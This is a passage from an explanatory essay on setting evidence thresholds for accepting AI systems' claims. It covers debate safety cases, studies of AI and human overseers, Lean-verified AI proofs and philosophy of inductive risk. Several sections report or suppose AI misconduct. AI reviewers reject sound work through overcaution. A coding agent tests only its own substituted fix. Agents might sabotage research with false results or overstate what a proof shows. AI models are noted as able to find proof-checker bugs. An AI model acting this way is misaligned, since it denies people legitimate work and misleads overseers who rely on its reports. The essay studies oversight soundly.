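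Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what else a developer would have to show. A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. It depends on four claims:

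1. Training has made the agent good at debate.
2. Being good at debate means that the agent is mostly honest.
3. The agent will not become much less honest while in use.
4. The setting can tolerate some errors.

Theorems about debate mainly support the second claim. The other claims depend on how training goes and how the company uses the agent. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects that safety cases for AI alignment tend to justify a system after its developers have built it, whereas other safety-critical industries use them to reduce hazards throughout a system's life.

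The fourth claim is necessary because "mostly honest" still allows some false reports. The company may be able to tolerate these reports if it repeats important experiments before relying on the results.

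## How strict human and AI overseers are in practice

A company that plans to tolerate some false claims needs to know how many its overseers accept and how many true claims they reject. Researchers usually report accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, but this can hide both numbers. Suppose two overseers each judge 100 true and 100 false claims about the refund code, and that accepting a false claim costs $90,000 while rejecting a true one costs $10,000.

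| | Lenient overseer | Strict overseer |
|---|---|---|
| True claims rejected | 2 | 18 |
| False claims accepted | 18 | 2 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Cost of the errors | $1,640,000 | $360,000 |

The two overseers are equally accurate, but the lenient one's mistakes cost more than four times as much. If 180 of the 200 claims were true and the error rates stayed the same, the lenient overseer's accuracy would rise to 96% and the strict one's would fall to 84%. Each one's mistakes would then cost the company $360,000.

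### AI overseers that reject sound work

The AI overseers that Chen and colleagues tested almost never accepted a flawed recommendation, but they rejected many sound ones. Each of the 19 tasks started with a request, such as to find the best French restaurant in Nashville with low prices, good food and good service. The overseer saw several restaurants, excerpts from Yelp reviews and another AI's recommendation, which either met every requirement or failed exactly one. When it failed one, an excerpt always revealed the failure.

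The researchers kept the recommendation and the reviews fixed and varied the account of how the recommending AI had done its work. Each overseer judged every recommendation under four conditions: with no account, with a four-step summary, with a longer account that went through each requirement in turn, and with that longer account plus a statement that the AI had re-checked one particular requirement. For flawed recommendations, that was the requirement they broke, so the statement was false.

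Five models gave 4,551 usable judgments. They caught 99% to 100% of the flawed recommendations whichever account they saw, and they named the broken requirement in 98% of those cases. But each step up in the account's detail multiplied the odds of rejecting a sound recommendation by about 1.44. For an overseer that wrongly rejects 39% of sound work, one step would raise that rate to about 48%.

The researchers also varied whether each review excerpt was labeled with the restaurant it described. The table shows how often the three models with publicly downloadable weights rejected sound recommendations.

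| Overseer | No labels, no account | No labels, fullest account | Labels, no account | Labels, fullest account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58% | 96% | 25% | 65% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 53% | 75% | 26% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 58% | 5% | 30% |

Without labels, overseers explained about 60% of their false rejections by saying they couldn't tell which restaurant a review was about. That complaint is reasonable, since their instructions were to check claims against the evidence. Labels eliminated it and cut the odds of false rejection by about two-thirds. In roughly half of the remaining false rejections, the overseer objected that no review confirmed that some requirement was met. Even with labels, longer accounts led these three models to reject sound work more often.

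The other two overseers, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, were frontier models when the experiment ran. Without labels, their false rejection rates rose from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%, respectively. These increases could be due to chance. The experiment can't show why these two were steadier than the other three, because the five models differ in size, developer and training, and these two come from the same company.

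Whether the extra strictness is worthwhile depends on how many of the recommendations are sound. Without labels, a detailed account cut false acceptances from 1.4% to zero but raised false rejections from 39% to 60%. If half the recommendations are sound, the account is worth providing only when a false acceptance is at least 15 times as bad as a false rejection, and this threshold rises to 135 times if nine in ten are sound. The release engineer considers a false acceptance 9 times as bad, so withholding the account would be better in both cases.

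The tasks were small and built from templates, and the evidence of each flaw was always on screen. When an agent skips half the files in a review, its overseer has no such evidence and might wrongly accept a confident account of the work. This experiment could not have detected that kind of error.

### Stricter verdicts on code

AI code reviewers can show the same tendency. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) lists the reasons AI models give for rejecting correct programs, including requirements that nobody stated, runtime errors that don't exist, and complaints about speed or style.

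In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) had six newer models review short Python and Java programs. Asking for an explanation and a fix as well as a verdict raised the false rejection rate from 10.6% to 16.0%, while false acceptance stayed at about 1%.

Many of those rejections were right. Farrag found faults in 79 of the 424 programs the test set had counted as correct. With the labels corrected, false rejection rose only from 3.7% to 5.9%. Farrag searched mainly among programs the models had rejected, so the corrected rates may be slightly too low.

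Requiring models to explain their judgments can still be worth the extra false rejections. If 10 out of 100 programs were faulty, models that had to explain themselves would wrongly reject about two more programs than models that didn't, but would also supply about nine fixes that pass the tests. At the payments company's costs, each fix would have to save about $2,000 to make up for the additional delays.

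Stronger models were less strict in the two pairs that Farrag compared. When asked for an explanation and a fix, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8% of the programs labelled correct, while the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 18.6%. A coding agent using GPT-6.2 Astra could run code but still rejected 18.2% of the programs labelled correct in one part of the test set. It ran commands in 171 of its 300 reviews, and in 168 of those it replaced the program with its own fix and tested only the fix.

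### People who accept too much

Human overseers often require too little evidence. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. *Confirmation bias* is the broader tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes.

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) paid 106 freelancers to each judge GPT-4's answers to 48 questions on law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. The model was right 75% of the time, and the researchers told participants that it was usually but not always right. After seeing each answer, participants spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4.

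People with the list were right 73% of the time and people without it 74%, and neither group did better than someone who accepted every answer unread. Doing research made participants more confident in the model's answers even when those answers were wrong. One participant who accepted a wrong answer reported finding "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". The search would probably have found nothing whether the answer was right or wrong, so finding nothing had a likelihood ratio close to 1 and was no reason for greater confidence.

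This participant accepted an answer because nothing contradicted it, whereas Chen and colleagues' stricter overseers rejected recommendations for lack of confirming evidence.

The accuracy figures don't show how often the freelancers accepted wrong answers, but an earlier experiment allows an estimate. In the extended version, *Confirmation bias* (2025), 192 people each questioned GPT-3.5 before answering four questions, one of which the model had originally got wrong. People answered 72 of the 192 questions the model had got wrong correctly, and their overall accuracy of 71% implies that they were right on about 82% of the others. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model had argued for the correct answer during the conversation, so people overruled it less often than the total suggests.

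Half of these participants had also read the model's arguments for both possible answers. They did better on the questions the model had got wrong, though the improvement in overall accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance. Recchia and colleagues caution that their results come from simple methods and non-expert judges, and are weak evidence about stronger protocols such as full debate.

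Other experiments have found similar results with easier puzzles and with experts. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles and access to an AI assistant that was sometimes wrong. Participants accepted its faulty reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7%, according to Kyle Orland's *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*. Faulty advice still lowered accuracy when Shaw and Nave offered incentives.

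*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms, some with a deliberately wrong AI rating. Wrong ratings cut very experienced radiologists' accuracy from 82.3% to 45.5% and inexperienced radiologists' accuracy from 79.7% to 19.8%.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work. If the release engineer can accept a patch with one click but has to fill in a form to reject it, the form lowers the threshold for accepting patches, whatever the written policy requires.

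### People who accept too little

People can also be too strict, especially once they have made up their minds. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. When the AI disagreed with a person and was right, people adopted its answer only 34% of the time. When it disagreed and was wrong, they kept their own correct answer 80% of the time.

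The AI was right in about 62% of these disagreements, but people's final answers were right in only about 52%, so they would have done better by always accepting the AI's answer. They were poor at telling good advice from bad, with a d′ of only about 0.4, and they required too much evidence before changing their minds.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that pathologists who had already made their own estimates also rarely switched to the AI's side of a clinical cut-off. They did so in 67 of 560 assessments, and in 38 of those 67 they replaced a correct judgment with a wrong one.

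Forming a view before seeing the AI's answer may therefore protect people from automation bias but also lead them to reject more correct answers. It isn't enough by itself, since the freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' study also recorded an initial view. Most of them knew little about the subjects, though, so they had less reason to stick with that view.

Berger and colleagues propose having a person and an AI judge each case separately, with a second person deciding when they disagree. This raised accuracy by about 4.5 percentage points on average. But final decisions were right 10.4 points more often when the AI was right and 11.9 points less often when it was wrong. Since the AI was right 77% of the time, that means about eight fewer false rejections and nearly three more false acceptances per 100 cases. The method reduces the total harm from errors only if a false acceptance is less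 than about three times as bad as a false rejection, so it would make the payments company worse off.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output, is the only psychological bias the EU's AI Act names. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable human overseers to remain aware of it. An overseer who responds to a warning about this bias by rejecting more claims of every kind will accept fewer false ones, but won't get any better at telling them from true ones.

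### Measuring the threshold an overseer applies

The engineer can measure how strict an overseer is by mixing claims known to be true or false into its ordinary work and recording how often it rejects the true ones and accepts the false ones. Counting only the false claims it catches would give a perfect score to an overseer that rejects everything. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends including statements that are true but surprising, to identify overseers who reject whatever looks odd. The engineer also needs to check the true and false labels carefully, because an overseer that finds a real fault in a claim labelled true will look too strict, as some of Farrag's reviewers did.

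The two error rates show which threshold the overseer is applying. In the bell-curve model, the false acceptance rate gives t and the false rejection rate then gives d′. The weakest evidence that the overseer accepts has a likelihood ratio of

e^(d′ × (t − d′/2))

In Chen and colleagues' unlabelled tasks, the five overseers together had a t of about 2.15 and a d′ of 2.42 when they saw no account of the work, which makes the ratio about 10. Because half of the recommendations were sound, the overseers were in effect requiring a 91% probability that a recommendation was sound before accepting it. When they saw the detailed account, t was 2.92 and d′ was 2.66, which makes the ratio about 70 and the required probability nearly 99%.

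An engineer who wanted a 90% threshold would have got roughly that from the overseers without the account, and a far stricter one with it. The 99% figure is rough because the overseers accepted none of about 285 flawed recommendations at that level of detail. A false acceptance rate of zero would imply an infinite threshold, so researchers add half an error to the count, and the estimate depends partly on that correction.

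The engineer should repeat the measurement whenever the display changes, because a shift in the threshold may not affect accuracy. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people whether sets of words contained a given theme. Some saw an AI's recommendation, which was right 70% of the time. Recommendations lowered the amount of evidence people needed before saying the theme was present, but did not significantly change their accuracy. People who knew more about such puzzles had a higher d′, but their thresholds were no different. Others had tools for exploring the evidence but saw no recommendation. Their threshold was about the same as that of people with no AI help, but they took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for people who saw only a recommendation.

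An overseer's stated confidence may not show when it has wrongly rejected sound work. Qwen3-Next-80B reported an average confidence of 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected sound work and 94.9 when it correctly accepted it. Gemma's confidence was 91.3 for correct acceptances but 75.6 for wrong rejections, so an engineer could send its less confident rejections to a person for a second look. Qwen's confidence was nearly the same in both cases, so it would make more sense to label the evidence and remove the worker's account before Qwen reviews the work.

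## Accepting mathematical proofs written by AI

Mathematicians had published criteria for judging AI-written proofs before the most famous one appeared. On 12 November 2026, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians, set out four tests for a proof that comes with code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematics. Eight days later, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, as 17 million lines of Lean. On 21 November, the people who build and use Lean certified the proof as correct because it had passed all four tests (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026).

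Claimed proofs of famous conjectures need a demanding test because few are correct. If one in 1,000 claimed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis is correct, mathematicians who want to be 99% sure of a proof they accept need a check with a likelihood ratio of about 99,000. Even a check that passed every correct proof could pass at most about one in 99,000 incorrect ones.

### What Lean checks

In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) describes a formal proof as one that has passed an exhaustive check, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a small program called the *kernel* does this checking. Other parts of Lean help people and AI systems write proofs, but the kernel checks the finished proof and rejects it if any step breaks the rules, regardless of how confident the tone or tidy the summary.

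The kernel doesn't check whether the formal statement means what people think it means. Xena gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. A natural way to write this in Lean refers to "natural numbers", but Lean's include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The formal statement is therefore false, and nobody could prove it. A mathematician who blamed the proof instead of the statement would reject a true theorem.

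The opposite mistake makes a statement too easy to prove. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately wrote a misleading version that relies on the fact that Lean's subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero. In Lean, 3 + 3 − 20 is 0, so the primes 3 and 3 appear to sum to 20, and to every other even number from 6 up. All six kernel checks accepted the proof. Exact arithmetic on 999,998 even numbers showed that the pair sums to only one of them, 6.

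### OpenAI's 722 papers

The four questions in Xena were written with a recent release in mind. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced new results from an unreleased model. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and that there were 722 papers in 372 families of results. Many papers came with Lean code. OpenAI's notes, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), warned that some of the results without Lean code "could have issues".

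OpenAI has since withdrawn three papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. This is weak evidence for Lean, because about 60% of the papers had no code, so three papers withdrawn at random would all lack it about 21% of the time. The evidence is even weaker if one mistake affected all three. Other errors may remain undiscovered because most of the papers are very hard to read. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) calls most of the write-ups "impenetrable".

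Published figures for how much of the release has Lean code don't agree:

| Source | Date | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) | 8 October | 162 of 722 papers (22%) have their main result checked |
| Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math* | 10 October | 42% have a complete Lean certificate |
| Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* | 11 November | About a third of results have formal proofs |
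| Xena | 12 November | About 45% of papers have some Lean code; 290 theorems have code |

Xena's two figures, 45% and 290, conflict if both count papers, because 45% of 722 papers is 325, and 290 is only 40%. The 45% most likely refers to families. OpenAI's repository marks Lean code by family, and a family contains about two papers on average, so a family can have code when some of its papers do not. The figure of 162 would also make more sense as a count of families, because 162 of 372 families is 44%. OpenAI has also been adding code since the release, so counts from different dates may not match.

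A paper can come with Lean code that doesn't check its main theorem. For about 38 of the 290 papers with Lean code, the code doesn't state that theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never said otherwise. Excluding those 38 leaves about 252 papers, or 35% of the release, which is close to Quanta's "about a third".

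### The four tests

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* classifies unreviewed AI-written proofs as potentially malicious. Soundness in interactive proofs rests on the same worst-case assumption. Each of the four tests guards against a different way of wrongly accepting a proof, but each can also lead people to wrongly reject one if they apply it carelessly.

| Test | False acceptance it prevents | False rejection it can cause |
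|---|---|---|
| Does the Lean statement match the informal one? | Accepting a valid proof of something else | A reader misunderstands a correct definition |
| Does the code compile? | Accepting code that Lean can't turn into a finished proof | The computer runs out of memory, or has a newer version of Lean |
| Does the code prove the theorem as stated? | Accepting a proof with a gap, an extra assumption or a substituted statement | A sound proof uses a harmless assumption missing from the approved list |
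| Does the code exploit a bug in the official kernel? | Accepting a false proof that one checker misses | Another checker can't handle a sound proof |

A person who understands the mathematics has to do the first test, and the amount they must read varies widely. OpenAI's paper on a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis has a nine-line formal statement built on a standard definition, while the startup Axiom's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of those definitions carefully. The best evidence that they are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

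Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports that the site's AI-written pages rely on 26 Lean files, and that six kernels accepted all of them. But when AI agents compared the pages with the code, they found thirteen sentences that claimed more than the files prove. The mechanical checks could not have caught these sentences because the proofs themselves were correct.

The second test can fail for reasons unrelated to the mathematics. Two of the site's files stopped compiling under the newest version of Lean, and both were repaired without changing the theorems. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's computer ran out of memory. The author declined to make any claim about the proof until Anthropic provided a machine with 500 gigabytes of memory. The code compiled on that machine, so counting the first attempt as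 a failed test would have wrongly rejected the proof.

For the third test, an overseer can use a tool called Comparator. The Lean Language Reference recommends first writing the theorem's statement in a trusted file, separate from the submitted proof. Comparator then builds the proof in an isolated environment, so malicious code can't interfere with the check. According to Reservoir, a catalogue of Lean packages, a pass guarantees that the submission proves the trusted statement, uses only approved *axioms* (assumptions that need no proof) and passes the kernel's check. The guarantee depends on the kernel being correct. If the overseer also runs a second kernel, only one of the two has to be correct.

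Some Lean users asked for this kind of strictness well before the recent wave of AI proofs. In an online discussion in May 2025, Rute (2025) wanted a checker that would never accept a false proof, even if it rejected a few valid ones it couldn't handle.

### When the kernel is wrong

In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Lean accepted the disproof, but it wasn't valid. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), by Lean's chief architect, explains that the kernel skipped a check on certain complicated definitions and so let a meaningless expression through. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of a contradiction, from which anything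 follows. The developers pushed a fix within an hour of that report.

Nanoda, an independent checker, did check the part that the official kernel skipped, but a week-old version had a different bug that made it accept the meaningless expression. Two independent checkers would rarely miss the same false proof by chance, but a proof built to exploit bugs in both would pass. Kumar thought the timing was coincidental but couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

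Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, though he had not seen an AI agent try to exploit one without being asked to. In response, he supervised Anthropic's Claude as it wrote a checker, con-leche, and proved that it can't accept a proof of a false statement. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that con-leche can check Lean's main mathematical library, Mathlib, in about 100 seconds, so the extra assurance takes very little time.

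The proof about con-leche assumes that standard set theory is consistent, and it doesn't cover the software that turns con-leche's code into a running program. That software can have bugs too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that made compiled code and Lean's logical definition give different answers about a piece of text, which was enough to produce a bogus proof of Fermat's theorem. The developers have since fixed the bug. To reduce this risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into another language, Rust, and prove that the translation follows the same checking procedure. A compiler bug would have to appear in both languages to make both programs accept a false proof.

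This is somewhat circular because Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, so a bug in that kernel could have hidden a flaw in con-leche. But a false theorem would still have to get past con-leche and any other checkers people ran.

### Certifying the Riemann hypothesis

The first test was unusually easy here because Mathlib already contained a short formal version of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. The hypothesis says that all zeros of the zeta function, apart from certain well-understood ones, have real part 1/2. Alpöge's code proved Mathlib's version, so nobody had to check whether a new definition had changed the problem.

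*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) recorded the other checks as they ran. All 175,187 files compiled without errors, and the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. Dozens of other people also compiled the code and got the same exported proof. Comparator and a separate comparison tool in con-leche confirmed that the theorem matched Mathlib's statement. Lean's official kernel accepted the proof, as did con-leche, its Rust translation and several checkers by other programmers.

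Some checkers did not accept the proof at first. The versions of con-leche and its translation that came with the latest Lean release gave no verdict because they didn't support one kind of definition in the proof. A newer version of con-leche that supported it accepted the proof. Another checker, lean4lean, hit its default time limit on five files and passed them once Sutherland raised the limit. An overseer who counted every result other than "accept" as a rejection would have turned down a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Sutherland instead recorded what had stopped each checker and dealt with the cause, without relaxing the requirement that every step be valid.

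### Trusting the certificate

Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician at the Université du Québec à Montréal, believes theorems that Lean has checked, but in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) he calls this "basically an appeal to authority". He thinks mathematicians should resist a claim until an argument convinces them personally, and that a certificate is a poor substitute for that process.

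One reply is that anyone can inspect this authority. Sutherland published the exported proof with instructions for checking it, which takes about 100 gigabytes of memory and 70 gigabytes of disk space. A doubter can choose among dozens of checkers or write a new one. Most mathematicians won't do this, so they will still be trusting other people, but any of those people could have shown the result to be wrong if it were.

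Rerunning a checker doesn't explain why the theorem is true, so Friedman's point about understanding still holds. Avigad and colleagues, who include some of Lean's most experienced users, also think that much of a formal proof's value lies in what mathematicians can learn and build from it. But a mathematician deciding whether to accept the theorem and rely on it in further work mainly needs the chance of error to be very small, and the checks give good evidence that it is.

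The certificate also doesn't cover a written argument published alongside the code. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *NAVIER–STOKES LOST IN TRANSLATION* that the Lean proof of OpenAI's earlier result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, doesn't correspond to the written proof. They also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. Neither point casts doubt on a theorem whose formal statement people have read and understood, so an overseer can accept such a theorem and still reject the written argument for it.

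### Proofs that have to wait

For proofs already in formal code, Lean largely avoids the usual trade-off between false acceptance and false rejection because it separates valid proofs from invalid ones very reliably. But requiring a Lean check would still exclude correct proofs that nobody has formalised. In 2013, Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. His argument eventually grew to more than 500 pages, and Quanta Magazine reports that it was formally verified only in November 2026.

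About 432 of OpenAI's papers had no Lean code in Xena's count. If 95% of them are right, a mathematician who refuses to rely on any of them gives up about 410 true results to avoid about 22 false ones. That is worthwhile only if relying on a false result is more than 19 times as bad as going without a true one. Waiting for a formal proof does less harm than rejecting a result permanently, and that harm shrinks as formalisation gets faster. Hales estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took around 20 years of human work. Anthropic's agents formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days in September 2026, and by November they could do it in 30 hours.

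The release engineer can use this approach for some claims. For example, they could write a formal statement that the refund code never pays a customer more than they spent, and require the coding agent to prove it. But whether the patch is safe to release also depends on how the bank's systems behave, what customers do and which harms the company cares about. A proof about the code wouldn't cover these, and an agent could easily report it as if it showed that the patch was safe to release.

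"This AI system is safe" is harder still to state formally. Experts agree on what the Riemann hypothesis means, even though nobody has proved it. Nobody has a comparable definition of safety that covers everything a system might do and everyone it might affect, so there is no agreed statement whose proof a kernel could check.

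## Who should set the threshold, and how

Somebody has to decide how much doubt about a claim is tolerable, which means judging how much harm to risk, and to whom. The person who knows the evidence best may not be the right person to make that judgment. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether experts can avoid making such judgments.

### The argument from inductive risk

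Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists have to make ethical judgments in the course of doing science. The argument has three premises:

1. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their job.
2. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough.
3. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be.

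Rudner compared a drug that might contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient with a batch of belt buckles that might be defective. People would want to be much more confident that the drug was safe than that the buckles were sound. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves that question.

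Henschen's *How Strong Is the Argument From Inductive Risk* traces the term "inductive risk" to the philosopher Carl Hempel in 1965. The term means the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one.

The second premise is hard to dispute, since even a machine-checked proof leaves a small chance of a bug in the checker. The third is close to the expected-cost rule. Rudner's examples cover only the harm from wrongly accepting a claim, but wrongly rejecting one can also do harm, for example by keeping a safe drug from patients, so the threshold depends on the harm from both errors. Most later debate has been about the first premise.

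### Reporting a probability instead

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, argued that if accepting a hypothesis means weighing the harm from a mistake, scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses at all, because they can't know how others will use them.

Jeffrey considers the claim that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. A doctor might want to give the vaccine to children, and a vet might want to give it to pet monkeys. The same evidence could be good enough for the vet but not for the doctor, so a scientist who simply accepts or rejects the claim will serve one of them badly. Applying the strictest standard to every use would be wrong for all the less dangerous ones. Jeffrey concluded that the scientist should either report a probability and let the doctor and the vet each decide, or make a separate decision for each use.

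Designers of coding agents should have them report the probability that a patch is safe, because a release engineer can't compare a bare "safe to release" with the threshold for a particular system. Suppose the evidence makes a patch 80% likely to be safe. The engineer should reject it for the main payments system, where the threshold is 90%, but could accept it for a system that stops automatically after $5,000 of unusual refunds, where the threshold is 33%.

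Rudner had already answered the suggestion that scientists should just report probabilities. He argued that a scientist who reports that a hypothesis is 80% likely has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 80%, and must have decided that the evidence for it was good enough. Jeffrey replied that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either. But he counted Rudner's objection among the most serious difficulties for his view, and admitted that they might be fatal. Another difficulty was that the view looks nothing like ordinary science, because textbooks state Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching a probability.

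Rudner's reply matters less to an overseer than to a philosopher who wants science to be free of values. The engineer makes the same two decisions if the patch's probability of being safe is anywhere between 75% and 85%. How carefully to estimate that probability depends on the potential harm only when the range includes a threshold.

### Scientific standards of acceptance

The philosopher Isaac Levi thought that scientists do accept hypotheses but can do so without judging the practical harm from error. Audi (1982) explains in *On the Moral Neutrality of Scientific Acceptance* that Levi argued in 1960 that a scientist can accept a hypothesis with no practical aim in mind. The rules of scientific inference can supply the minimum probability required for acceptance, so on Levi's view someone committed to those rules needs no further value judgment. Levi did not say at the time whether the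 rules would give every scientist the same minimum.

Audi agrees that whether a hypothesis is scientifically acceptable is a separate question from whether it is reasonable to act on it. A scientist might accept that a drug is not toxic and still oppose putting it into general use until there is more evidence.

The release engineer can't use Levi's argument to decide when to release a patch, because for the engineer, accepting the claim means acting on it. But a company could use the argument to make agents' reports more useful. It could reserve the word "verified" for kinds of claims that have proved true at least 99% of the time, regardless of who benefits from them. The engineer would then know how reliable a "verified" claim was and could decide separately whether 99% was enough to release a patch.

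### Value judgments inside the evidence

The philosopher Heather Douglas argues that experts still have to make value judgments when someone else makes the final decision, because producing the evidence also involves uncertain choices. Her *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* describes a 1978 study in which researchers gave rats one of three doses of dioxin, or none, for two years and then examined slides of their livers for tumours. Over the next fourteen years, three other groups re-examined the slides and reached different conclusions about how many rats had cancer. An industry-sponsored review in the 1990s contributed to weaker water-quality standards in Maine.

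Pathologists have to decide whether to call each borderline slide cancerous. Calling too many cancerous leads to needless regulation, and calling too few cancerous leaves people exposed to a carcinogen. Their choices may determine whether the cancer rate a regulator sees is above or below the regulator's threshold.

A coding agent makes similar choices. Suppose it runs 200 tests of the refund code, and six fail once but pass on a second attempt. If the agent treats those six tests as unreliable, it reports that everything passed, and its record on such reports implies a 96% chance that the patch is safe. If it treats the failures as signs of an intermittent fault, the chance might be 70%. The engineer's threshold is 90%, so the agent's treatment of six tests in effect decides whether the company releases the patch.

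Douglas considers getting around this by estimating the uncertainty in such choices and carrying it through to the final result. This can be impractical, as when a study of a rare cancer relies on death certificates and nobody knows how often they are wrong. The estimate is also itself uncertain, which is a problem Rudner raised. Douglas writes that, to her knowledge, Rudner's critics never addressed this problem, although Jeffrey had tried to in 1956.

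Later philosophers disagree about how much of Rudner's conclusion holds. Dressel, in *Inductive risk*, argues that an idealised scientist who reasons perfectly with probabilities would not have to make these value judgments. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, thinks critics were right to criticise Rudner's version of the argument, but that people who advise policy makers must make such judgments for practical reasons. Both could be right, since no real adviser, human or AI, can report every uncertainty perfectly.

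MacGillivray (2019) recommends making value judgments within a structured analysis of the decision rather than through informal choices during risk assessment. The engineer can do this by writing a rule for borderline evidence, such as counting a test that fails once as a failure until someone finds the cause. Or the agent could report both the 96% and the 70% and say what the difference depends on.

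### Comparing the candidates

Many people and institutions could set the threshold for accepting an AI system's claims. The table compares them on how much they know, what might bias them, who can hold them to account and how much they stand to lose from a mistake.

| Candidate | Knowledge | Conflict of interest | Answers to | Exposure to harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Knows the system best, individual uses less well | Profits when others accept its claims | Customers, regulators, courts | Lost sales, liability |
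| Deployer, such as the payments company | Knows its own costs of error | Saves money by releasing quickly | Customers, courts | Part of the loss |
| Users | Know their own circumstances | May ignore harm to others | Few people | Often high |
| Expert community | Judges evidence well | Reputations, industry ties | Peers | Varies by field |
| Independent auditor | Depends on access | Often paid by the company it audits | Accreditors, clients | Mainly reputation |
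| Regulator | Sees many companies, often with less technical detail | Takes more blame for visible errors | Elected officials, courts | Low |
| Court | Learns the facts of a dispute, usually after the harm | Little | Higher courts | Low |
| Elected body | Hears from the public, has limited expertise | Lobbying | Voters | Represents those exposed |

The developer and the deployer usually know the most, but they don't bear all of the harm. The payments company based its threshold of 0.9 on its own losses, $90,000 for a faulty release and $10,000 for a delay. Suppose a faulty release would also cost customers $300,000 in overdraft fees and missed payments that the company never reimburses. The total cost of a false acceptance would then be $390,000, and the threshold should be 0.975. If the company counted only its own losses, it would release patches that do more harm than good, even if it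 were honest and competent.

A regulator can make the opposite mistake. If the public blames it for faulty releases but never notices delays, the regulator might treat the $10,000 cost of delay as $1,000 and demand 99.7% confidence in a patch. Regulators therefore need a way to identify the good patches they hold back.

When nearly all the harm from an error falls on the person deciding, that person should generally be free to choose how much evidence to require. Someone using an AI system to pick a film can accept its recommendation on slight evidence. Mathematicians have a good claim to set the tests for AI-written proofs because they are usually the ones who build on the theorems. Cryptographers' expertise is needed to estimate the risk in an encryption standard, but they have a weaker claim to decide how much risk is acceptable, because people who have never heard of the standard would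 suffer if it failed.

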